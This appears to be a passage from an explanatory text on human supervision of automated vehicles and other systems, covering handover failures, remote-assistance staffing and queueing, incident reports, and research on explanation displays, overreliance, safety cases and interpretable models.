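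People who supervise software agents face a similar choice between approving every step and intervening occasionally. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people used the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything to stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but these figures don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

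Bainbridge's argument applies less to assistants who answer requests all day, because the work keeps them in practice, but it still applies strongly to rare requests. An assistant may answer thousands of questions about parked vans before seeing a flooded junction or a failed brake. The delivery company should therefore mix simulated rare cases into ordinary shifts and count how many the assistants get right.

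### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. A few hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet (10.7 km), with the captain on a rest break and two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes what followed in its final report (2012).

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, software stops the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose most of their lift. Alternate law doesn't include that protection, so the crew lost it at the same moment they received manual control.

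The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled, all in roughly a minute. The other co-pilot had read out the message about alternate law, but neither identified the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the software rejected the angle readings the warning depended on whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but could not work out the problem either. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

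The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the plane was flyable throughout. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known pitch and thrust, but the BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised it, or manual flying in general, at high altitude. In 13 other cases the BEA examined, crews of A330s or similar Airbus planes temporarily lost their speed readings and kept control. So the handover didn't make a crash inevitable, but it left the outcome to two surprised people with an unfamiliar aircraft and very little time.

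The crash suggests that vehicles in the delivery fleet should not switch off a protection when they hand over control. If an assistant moves a vehicle remotely, the simple braking controller should stay active. If that controller has failed, the vehicle should stop and hand over control only after the assistant has acknowledged what no longer works.

### Insulin pumps that return to manual mode

Automated insulin pumps hand control back to their users far more often than airliners do to their pilots. US regulators approved the first one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. In its automatic mode, the pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background supply of insulin every few minutes. It leaves that mode if, for example, it has delivered insulin at its upper limit for four hours, or if glucose stays too high for too long. When the sensor readings are in doubt, it can deliver a fixed,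 cautious dose for up to 90 minutes before handing over. This is a degraded mode with a time limit, like those in the delivery fleet's ladder. After that, the user has to manage the insulin, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020). The insulin pumps were in automatic mode about 65% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. About 30% of the group gave up automatic mode within the six months. Rayhan Lal and colleagues followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61 in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), and 46% had stopped using the system after a year. Most of those who stopped blamed problems with the sensor.

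Both groups were small and came from specialist clinics, so other users may have done better. A later model, the 780G, required less work from its users. Medtronic employees and other researchers reported in 2022 that 4,120 users had kept it in automatic mode 94% of the time. Those users had chosen to upload their data, which people who gave up early would be less likely to do, but the difference from the two smaller groups is too large to dismiss.

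Each exit from the 670G's automatic mode could be justified as a precaution, but together the exits led many patients to return to fully manual treatment, which was probably worse for them than an imperfect automatic mode. The delivery company could make the same mistake if it added a request for human help for every new hazard it identified, and its assistants began to approve requests without looking closely.

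### What companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving cars or trucks how they use remote assistants. His office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help.

Waymo's published figures put about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, close to the delivery fleet's one for every 40. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. Each assistant covers fewer active cars when some are parked or charging, but Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential.

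The companies also gave some figures for the one-way delay between a vehicle and its assistants:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
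| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. With a delay of 250 ms in each direction, a delivery vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel 5 m after an event before the remote driver's response arrived, even if the driver reacted instantly. At 2 m/s it would travel 1 m. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

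A quarter of a second matters much less when an assistant is advising a waiting vehicle. Waymo wrote that its cars get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, so nearly all of that time is spent assigning the request and waiting for the assistant to think. The average doesn't show what happens on bad days, such as during the December 2025 power cut, when the delay that mattered was the wait for a free assistant.

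The most important missing number is therefore how often the cars request help. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 for each of 3,000 vehicles. Without the actual frequency, an outsider can't tell whether that leaves plenty of spare capacity or almost none. Waymo argued that the raw number would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. That concern is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing both the number of requests sent and the number answered.

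Motional disclosed what its requests for remote help were about, but not how many there were. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by about 89%. But the share would also have dropped if other requests had become more common, so we can't tell from it how busy the assistants are.

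The companies mostly rely on the vehicle to stop safely if nobody answers or the link fails. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an Aurora truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the firms offered evidence of how errors change over a shift. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

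### Wrong advice at a school bus

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait on that type of road. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

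The Waymo car then sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is 150 ms, and the bus was still displaying its signals when the car moved off. The simplest explanation is that the assistant misjudged the scene.

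A vehicle can reject a path suggested by a human supervisor if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject the supervisor's answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. In such cases the supervisor isn't a second layer of protection, because the vehicle has already handed over the decision.

A wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting briefly behind an ordinary bus, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. For questions like this, the delivery company should let one assistant tell a vehicle to wait but require two to tell it to go. If each wrongly said "go" once in 200 cases, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 40,000. In practice, they would look at the same video and share some errors, so the vehicle should also stay put for as long as its own cameras detect flashing lights.

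Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses with a software recall in December 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether that remedy was adequate. Better prompts or training for the human assistants may help, but a car that reliably recognised a school bus's signals wouldn't need to ask them.

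### How many assistants the delivery fleet needs

At one minute each, the delivery company's five assistants can answer 300 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each of the 200 vehicles sends a request once every two hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, so the assistants are busy a third of the time.

Some vehicles still wait because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and answer times follow an exponential distribution averaging one minute, as in the standard queueing model, about 3% of vehicles have to wait because all five assistants are busy. About 0.6%, or six vehicles a day, wait longer than the 30 seconds the company allows.

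Suppose a power cut or a storm raises the rate to three requests per hour of driving. If all 200 vehicles kept moving, they would make 600 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can answer. But waiting vehicles don't make new requests, so the queue grows only until the vehicles still moving make 300 requests an hour. At three requests each, that is 100 vehicles, and the other 100 stand still. Since the assistants answer 300 requests an hour, each vehicle waits 100/300 of an hour, or 20 minutes, per request.

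More generally, if each vehicle makes r requests per hour of driving and r is above 1.5, then

vehicles standing still = 200 − 300/r

minutes standing per request = 40 − 60/r

| Requests per vehicle-hour | Vehicles standing still | Time standing per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 150 | 30 minutes |

Delays grow abruptly as requests increase. If each vehicle went from one request every two hours to one an hour, hardly anyone would notice. At 1.2 an hour the assistants are about 80% busy, half the vehicles have to wait, and the average wait is about half a minute. Above 1.5, requests arrive faster than the assistants can handle them, and the queue keeps growing. Average waiting time gives a company little warning of this, so it should set its alert on the rate of requests, at perhaps 200 an hour across the fleet.

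### Comparing the remedies

The company could hire more assistants. It would need 14 to keep the share of vehicles waiting over 30 seconds to about 2% at 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day those 14 would be busy only 12% of the time, which is expensive and leaves them with little practice. Staff who normally do other work and can join within minutes would be cheaper. Even 14 people would need about seven minutes to answer 100 simultaneous requests, compared with 20 minutes for five people.

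When requests share a cause, giving one answer for a whole district is much more efficient. If 80% of the requests concern traffic lights that have lost power, an assistant can answer them all by marking the area once. The remaining 120 requests an hour would keep five assistants busy 40% of the time. But a mistake would reach every vehicle in the district, so the answer should expire after perhaps 10 minutes, and a second assistant should confirm it. It should also describe only a lasting condition, such as "the signals here are out, so treat each junction as a four-way stop". An assistant can't usefully tell 80 vehicles that the road is clear, because that varies between junctions and can change within seconds.

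The fleet's safe default is to park after 30 seconds without a reply. This doesn't shorten the queue, because a person still has to release each parked vehicle, but it moves up to 100 vehicles out of traffic if there are enough free kerb spaces. It is the only one of the three remedies that works if the radio link fails or the assistants have to leave their building, so the company needs it even if it also adopts the other two.

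The company can also shrink the fleet, as it would before a storm. Zoox told the senator in its reply that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if needed. When each delivery vehicle makes three requests an hour, only 100 are moving at any moment. If the company sent 120 back to the depot, the other 80 would make at most 240 requests an hour and would rarely wait long. The company would lose about a fifth of the jammed fleet's driving, but it would clear 100 stationary vehicles from the streets. This is well worth doing if the company acts early enough.

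The best order is to mark the district first, because that takes one person a minute, and then to shrink the fleet if requests are still above 200 an hour. Extra staff should handle the rest, which will mostly be unusual cases that need careful thought.

California considered a simpler rule. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses a bill that, as of June, would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five robotaxis. The committee cited Bogg and Birrell's finding that people monitor best when they have five to seven vehicles to watch. But that experiment measured constant monitoring, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests. With one assistant for every five vehicles, the delivery fleet would need 40 assistants, who would be busy 4% of the time on an ordinary day.

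Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised an earlier ratio of one to three, arguing that a fixed number does not account for how often vehicles send requests for help. The objection is right, but it would carry more weight if the companies disclosed that figure. Although a ratio is crude, an inspector can check it by counting people.

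The governor signed the bill in September 2026. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements. From July 2028, companies must track response times and report them to the state every quarter, send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, and notify cities when an outage affects their vehicles. The list doesn't include a staffing ratio.

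Response times are a better measure than a ratio, but their usefulness depends heavily on which waits companies must count. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, companies must already report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether several vehicles stopped at once. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the term covers only vehicles that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A delivery vehicle that blocked a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for an answer, then drove on, would not appear in those reports. Neither would over 96% of the stops Waymo logged during the power cut.

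## Explaining the system's state and choices to supervisors

When an assistant at the delivery company opens a request, they may know nothing about the vehicle, which will wait only 30 seconds before pulling over. In that time, they must be able to find the answers to six questions on the screen.

| Supervisor's question | Form of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What mode is it in? | Mode display, with what the mode takes away | Slow mode: no more than 5 m/s |
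| What does it perceive? | Camera picture with a box around each detected object | A box around the van, none around the cyclist |
| What will it do next? | Predicted path drawn on the picture | A line covering the next 5 s |
| What has changed? | Before-and-after note | The camera detects posts 6 m later than usual |
| What does it need from me? | One question, with the options compared and perhaps a stated confidence | Wait behind the van, or pass it? |
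| By when? | Countdown, with what happens if nobody answers | Parks in 20 s |

A mode's name is of little use to supervisors by itself. On Air France Flight 447, for example, the words "alternate law" didn't indicate that the protection against stalling was lost. Supervisors need to be even more cautious about a system's stated confidence, because a learned model can assign as high a confidence to a very strange image as to an ordinary one.

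In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine teleoperation experts to rate 57 items of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). The four who considered remote assistance all gave a 2 to the video, the vehicle's speed, the control mode and who is in control while an assistant is helping. Explanations of the software's decisions averaged 0.5 and confidence scores averaged 0.75. The experts were rating what should be on screen permanently, so these low ratings aren't evidence against showing an explanation when somebody needs it.

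Wolf and Diermeyer then had 36 people guide a simulated car with two versions of a screen. The version that showed fewer items while the car drove itself scored 76.6 out of 100 for usability, compared with 68.5 for the fixed version, and people finished 16% faster with it. But everyone used the fixed version first and then repeated the same scenario, so practice could explain the faster times.

### Comparing a manoeuvre with its alternatives

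People who ask why a system did something often want to know why it didn't do something else. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried out explanations of this kind, called contrastive explanations, for people supervising ships. The ship's planner gives each possible route a cost, which is the sum of separate costs for collision risk, breaches of the collision rules, changes of course and so on. It proposes the cheapest route. The explanation compares that route with an alternative and names the cost on which the proposal improves most, which is the f with the largest value of

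f(alternative) − f(proposal)

Suppose a delivery vehicle behind a parked van used this method. Waiting has a penalty of 1 for collision risk, 0 for traffic rules and 6 for delay, a total of 7. Passing the van has penalties of 5, 3 and 1, a total of 9. The explanation would be that waiting reduces the collision risk, for which its penalty is 4 lower. This is true, but it leaves out that the delay penalty for waiting is 5 higher and that the totals differ by only 2. The method includes only points in the proposal's favour, but an assistant deciding whether to overrule the vehicle also needs the points against it.

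Four experienced ship's officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They liked the explanations and found it useful to see an alternative route, but their ratings suggested a higher workload, and they were unsure whether they had enough information to decide. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the chart was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a different manoeuvre.

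The study can't establish whether the explanations led to better decisions, because it had no comparison group without explanations and the officers could pause and rewind freely. Jose and colleagues also warn that people may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. The planner knew the exact position of every ship, so the officers never had to judge an explanation based on wrong information about the scene.

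### Failures that give no warning

A system can't explain its response to a pedestrian it hasn't detected, but a supervisor may notice that the pedestrian is missing from its display. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the car neither handled nor warned about. One group had no extra display, and the other groups saw boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the path ran straight through it.

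The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points, where the average rating was 5.2 out of 7. Drivers who saw both displays rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, possibly because the view was cluttered. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 91. The planned path raised them by about 16 points, and both displays together raised them by about 21. The car had failed in all six events, so the drivers had little reason to trust it more.

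Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events, and the displays had no significant direct effect on the success rate. The researchers found an indirect effect, in which the displays raised drivers' awareness and more aware drivers succeeded more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, and a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. Only 12 drivers used each display, so the experiment could also easily have missed a modest direct benefit. The delivery company could reasonably show boxes by default and add the planned path when an assistant has to approve a movement.

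### Ground vehicles and aircraft

Supervising a drone is harder than supervising a car, partly because hazards can also come from above and below. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor both in simulation while up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 m/s. Hazards could start from 8 positions around the car and 14 around the drone. The participants used camera screens, a vibrating vest, or both. The vest used a code that they practised beforehand. The position of a vibration on the back stood for a horizontal direction, even for hazards ahead, and a vibration on the chest or abdomen meant that a drone was above or below. After each trial, the participants rated their awareness and workload, with these average results:

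| Display | Awareness, ground | Awareness, air | Workload, ground | Workload, air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The vest improved rated awareness without significantly changing workload, so appealing to a second sense may be a good way to attract an assistant's attention. Oddly, people rated themselves more aware with the screens off than with four camera views. The vest may have given them a clear answer or only made them feel informed. They also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards aloud, but the study's listed outcomes did not include the accuracy of those reports.

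The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. A harder task can therefore lower the score even if the person knows just as much. Also, the simulation itself triggered the vest's vibrations, so the vest never missed a hazard, whereas a real detector sometimes would.

### How explanations make wrong advice persuasive

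Explanations can fail to expose errors, and the clearest evidence comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In the study, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A program recommended one, and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a detailed display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, so a careful reader could find its mistakes.

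| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The detailed display improved every measure except the rejection of wrong advice, which barely changed. It raised the overall share of correct decisions from about 82.5% to 86.5%, so it was worth having. But if the delivery vehicles attached a suggested answer to each of their 1,000 requests a day, and 95% of the suggestions were right, assistants who rejected 73% of the wrong ones would still accept about 14 wrong suggestions a day.

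Some of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The program was right 90% of the time with the first label and 60% with the second, so the labels were accurate. These students rejected 74% of the wrong advice labeled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of the wrong advice labeled "highly" confident, and the labels brought no overall improvement. An accurate confidence score can therefore make the rare high-confidence mistake harder to catch.

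In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the same research group's experiments and found that detailed displays helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree. They also ran two experiments in which people could choose when to see the details. People chose to see them on 41% of missions. They did not do so more often when a mistake had worse consequences for them, and their decisions were no more accurate.

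Explanations have had stronger effects in other tasks. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found on three datasets that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the software's suggestion. When those with no experience of AI saw a text explanation, they switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion in 76.7% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong suggestion in 73.3%, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

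Showing that several sources agree can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with software that combined an assessment of photographs with one of technical specifications. People who saw that the two assessments agreed followed the software's advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

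In real systems, agreement is usually some evidence of being right, so it was reasonable for these people to follow it. Their failure to respond to disagreement is more worrying. When a delivery vehicle's camera places a pedestrian at 20 m and its radar at 14 m, the human assistant should become more cautious. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. They also cite evidence that making advice harder to accept reduces overreliance but takes more effort. The delivery company could do this by asking assistants for their own answer before showing them the vehicle's suggestion.

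Most of these participants were students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks, so trained assistants may do better. The company can find out only by testing its own staff.

### Testing whether an explanation helps

Ordinary accuracy hides overreliance. If a vehicle's suggestions are right 99% of the time, an assistant who accepts all of them without looking scores 99%. The company should therefore include many wrong suggestions in its tests. It should separately record H, the share of right suggestions that assistants accept, and F, the share of wrong ones they accept. Psychologists combine the two in a pair of measures:

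d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people distinguish right advice from wrong advice better, and a negative c means they lean towards agreeing. In the 2024 mission experiment, the detailed display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and moved c from −0.25 to −0.39. A company that looked only at d′ would see an improvement and miss that people rejected wrong advice barely more often than before.

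If ten assistants each judge 20 wrong suggestions and accept 27% of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, assuming the cases are independent. Half the assistants should use the new display first and half the old one, so that practice doesn't bias the comparison. Some wrong suggestions should also appear in simulated ordinary shifts, because people who expect mistakes check more carefully.

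The company can test a supervisor's awareness by freezing a simulated request, blanking the screen and asking what mode the vehicle is in, where the cyclist is and what the vehicle will do next. It then compares the answers with the simulator's record. Wang, Xing and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which such questions measured what people knew, while ratings given afterwards were more closely related to how confident people felt. The team used ratings in its own study because freezing the simulation would have disrupted the short trials.

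The usual workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. The delivery company should also measure how long assistants take to answer. If reading an explanation adds 15 seconds to a one-minute answer, five assistants can handle 240 requests an hour instead of 300. That is still more than enough for an ordinary day, when 100 requests arrive an hour. But if each vehicle makes three requests per hour of driving, the longer answers leave 120 vehicles standing still instead of 100, and each waits 30 minutes instead of 20.

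Trust should rise and fall with the system's reliability, so a test has to vary that reliability. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) varied it in a similar mission task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more detail helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program but not from a highly reliable one. A delivery vehicle that is nearly always right is like the highly reliable program, so its assistants may not examine the explanation closely enough.

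Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of any of this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. They also don't measure whether people followed the right advice. The company should still collect them, because assistants may ignore a display they dislike.

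### Keeping up with a system that adapts

Supervisors learn what is normal for a system, but that knowledge goes out of date when the system adapts. Suppose an assistant marks a district as blacked out, so that vehicles there stop asking about each dark traffic light. A colleague who starts a shift five minutes later sees few requests from the district and may conclude that the power is back. A vehicle whose brake multiplier has risen to 1.8 also looks normal on video when it stops, although its brakes have only 56% of their usual effect and the multiplier is close to its limit of 2.

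One remedy is for the system to report its own changes. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies and finds 24 that fit its definition of self-explainability, the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. It requires each explanation to include the conditions, the reason and the resulting behaviour. For the brakes, this could read: "The last three stops were weaker than requested. The brakes are probably wet. The multiplier has been raised from 1 to 1.8." An assistant would also need to know what to expect, for example that the vehicle will park if the multiplier reaches 2.

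One design in the review adapts the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. It monitors the system, analyses which behaviour needs explaining, uses a model of the system to build an explanation, and presents it. That model can also go out of date, so the explanation should use the multiplier's current value, not the one in the design documents.

Beyer and colleagues propose six levels of self-explainability. At level 0 a system explains nothing. At level 2 it recognises for itself when its behaviour needs explaining, and at level 5 it can explain everything it has done, will do or might do to any relevant audience. Most of the work they reviewed is conceptual, and they found no accepted standard for judging the explanations.

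Reporting every change would overwhelm the assistants, since the brief slowdowns after false alarms alone would produce about 12 messages a minute. The system should announce only changes that affect what an assistant should expect or decide, and record the rest for anyone who asks. Providing all details only on request would be risky, because people seldom opened them in the mission experiments.

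Adding explanations to a finished system is difficult if it never kept the necessary information. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) therefore proposes sending all of a robot's information to a central unit from the start. One part of the unit makes the main decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The other stores what led to each decision and answers questions about it.

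Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store. If an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the answer is that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. The robot can add a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is real. If someone asks why it can't go to waypoint X, the system tests the instruction without moving the robot and finds that X is too close to a waste drum. Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend giving less detail in emergencies.

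The delivery company could use such dry runs after each software update to show assistants how a vehicle would now respond to a flooded street. However, Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built their design, which leaves tasks such as recognising images to learned components. The design could show that a vehicle stopped because the camera software detected a person, but not why the software misclassified a bin as a person.

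### A message about a failing camera

The delivery company's register assumes that clean sensors can detect a person at 20 m. Suppose vehicle 112 detects two mapped posts in a row 6 m later than usual and enters slow mode. A poor message to the assistant would be:

> Vehicle 112: perception anomaly. Confidence 71%. Adaptive mode active. Acknowledge?

The assistant can't tell from this what the vehicle is doing, what the 71% refers to or what acknowledging the message will do. A better version would be:

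> **Vehicle 112, Mill Lane. Slow mode, maximum 5 m/s.**
> **Changed:** The front camera detected the last two posts 6 m late. It may not detect a person until they are 14 m away.
> **Needed:** Do you see dirt, fog or neither in the live picture?
> **Time left:** 30 s. If you don't answer, the vehicle will park 120 m ahead.

None of the answers lets the vehicle speed up. If the assistant chooses dirt, the vehicle parks for cleaning. If they choose fog, it stays in slow mode and the company slows other vehicles nearby. If they choose neither, it parks until somebody finds the cause.

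The message leaves out the software's own guess so that the assistant has to look at the picture. It also omits that three other vehicles on Mill Lane are detecting posts normally, which points to dirt. If the assistant chooses fog, the screen can show this conflicting evidence and prompt them to look again. The company should test the message with a case in which the picture is clear but the software can't find the posts because a road crew has moved them. If assistants still choose dirt, the wording is leading them to expect a fault in the camera.

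## Making the system open to assessment

An assistant who reads the message about vehicle 112 has 30 seconds to make a decision about one camera on one street. An assessor may have weeks, but has to judge what all 200 vehicles will do on every street, including in situations that haven't happened yet. The assessor needs to know how often a camera fails to detect a person at 20 m, in which conditions, whether a monitor detects the failure, and what the vehicle does next. A clear explanation of one decision doesn't provide this information. Tables of detection rates would, but an assistant couldn't use them in 30 seconds.

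The assessor also has to find out where the system stops being safe. At 10 m/s, a delivery vehicle can stop within 20 m on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.35, but at 0.33 it needs 20.5 m. The assessor cannot learn from a hundred successful stops on dry asphalt where that boundary lies or how the vehicle would detect that it had crossed it.

### A safety argument for slippery roads

A safety case links a claim to the evidence for it through smaller claims that an assessor can check one at a time. Suppose the delivery company claims that a vehicle on a slippery road will stop before it reaches a person standing 20 m ahead. This claim follows if four smaller claims are true.

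| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can stop within 20 m from 10 m/s if friction is at least 0.34, and from 5 m/s if it is at least 0.07 | Calculation, and braking tests on wet and icy tracks | Worn tyres and steep streets |
| It drives no faster than 5 m/s wherever friction is below 0.34 | Trials comparing its warning signs with measured friction | Ice may give no sign until the vehicle brakes |
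| It detects the person at 20 m in the weather that makes roads slippery | Detection tests in rain, snow and darkness | The training data contain few snowy streets |
| If the driving software doesn't brake, the simple controller does | Proof of the controller's logic, and tests with deliberate faults | The controller assumes braking at 4 m/s² |

The last claim conflicts with the others because the controller assumes harder braking than a road at the 0.34 limit allows. The company has to make the controller use the current friction estimate to resolve this conflict.

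The claim about driving slowly is the weakest. Suppose that in frosty weather the fleet crosses 400 icy stretches an hour, and that road temperature and slip reports from other vehicles make a vehicle slow down in time for 95% of them. Vehicles cross the other 20 at full speed. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a vehicle that detects a person 20 m ahead would still be moving at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) when it hit them. If somebody is standing there at one crossing in 10,000, there would be about one such collision in 500 hours of frost. If the true warning rate is 80%, there would be one in 125 hours. With 100 hours of frost a year, the fleet would have one such collision every five years at the 95% rate, or one every 15 months at 80%.

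The company will have little evidence about that percentage, because ice is rare and, when a vehicle slows down as a precaution, the company seldom finds out whether it needed to. An assessor could reasonably ask for a simpler rule, such as driving no faster than 5 m/s on any damp road below 3 °C. The vehicles would be slower on many safe roads, but the assessor could check a thermometer and a speed limit much more easily than an estimate of how well the fleet predicts ice.

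### Models simple enough to read

An assessor can check some models by reading them. If a rule for choosing speed depends on four temperature bands, three states of the road surface and whether another vehicle has just slipped, it has 24 cases, and a person can check them all in an afternoon.

Inspecting a model can reveal errors that don't affect its test results. In a well-known case described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), a rule-based model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have endangered these patients. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. A neural network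 in the same project was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Readable rules work less well for cameras, because no short list of rules can recognise a person from a million pixels. Even a model made of readable rules can be too large for anyone to follow. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. For the delivery fleet, it makes sense to use readable rules for choosing speeds, changing modes and adjusting the brakes, and to accept that detecting people needs another method.

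### Readable rules about an opaque model

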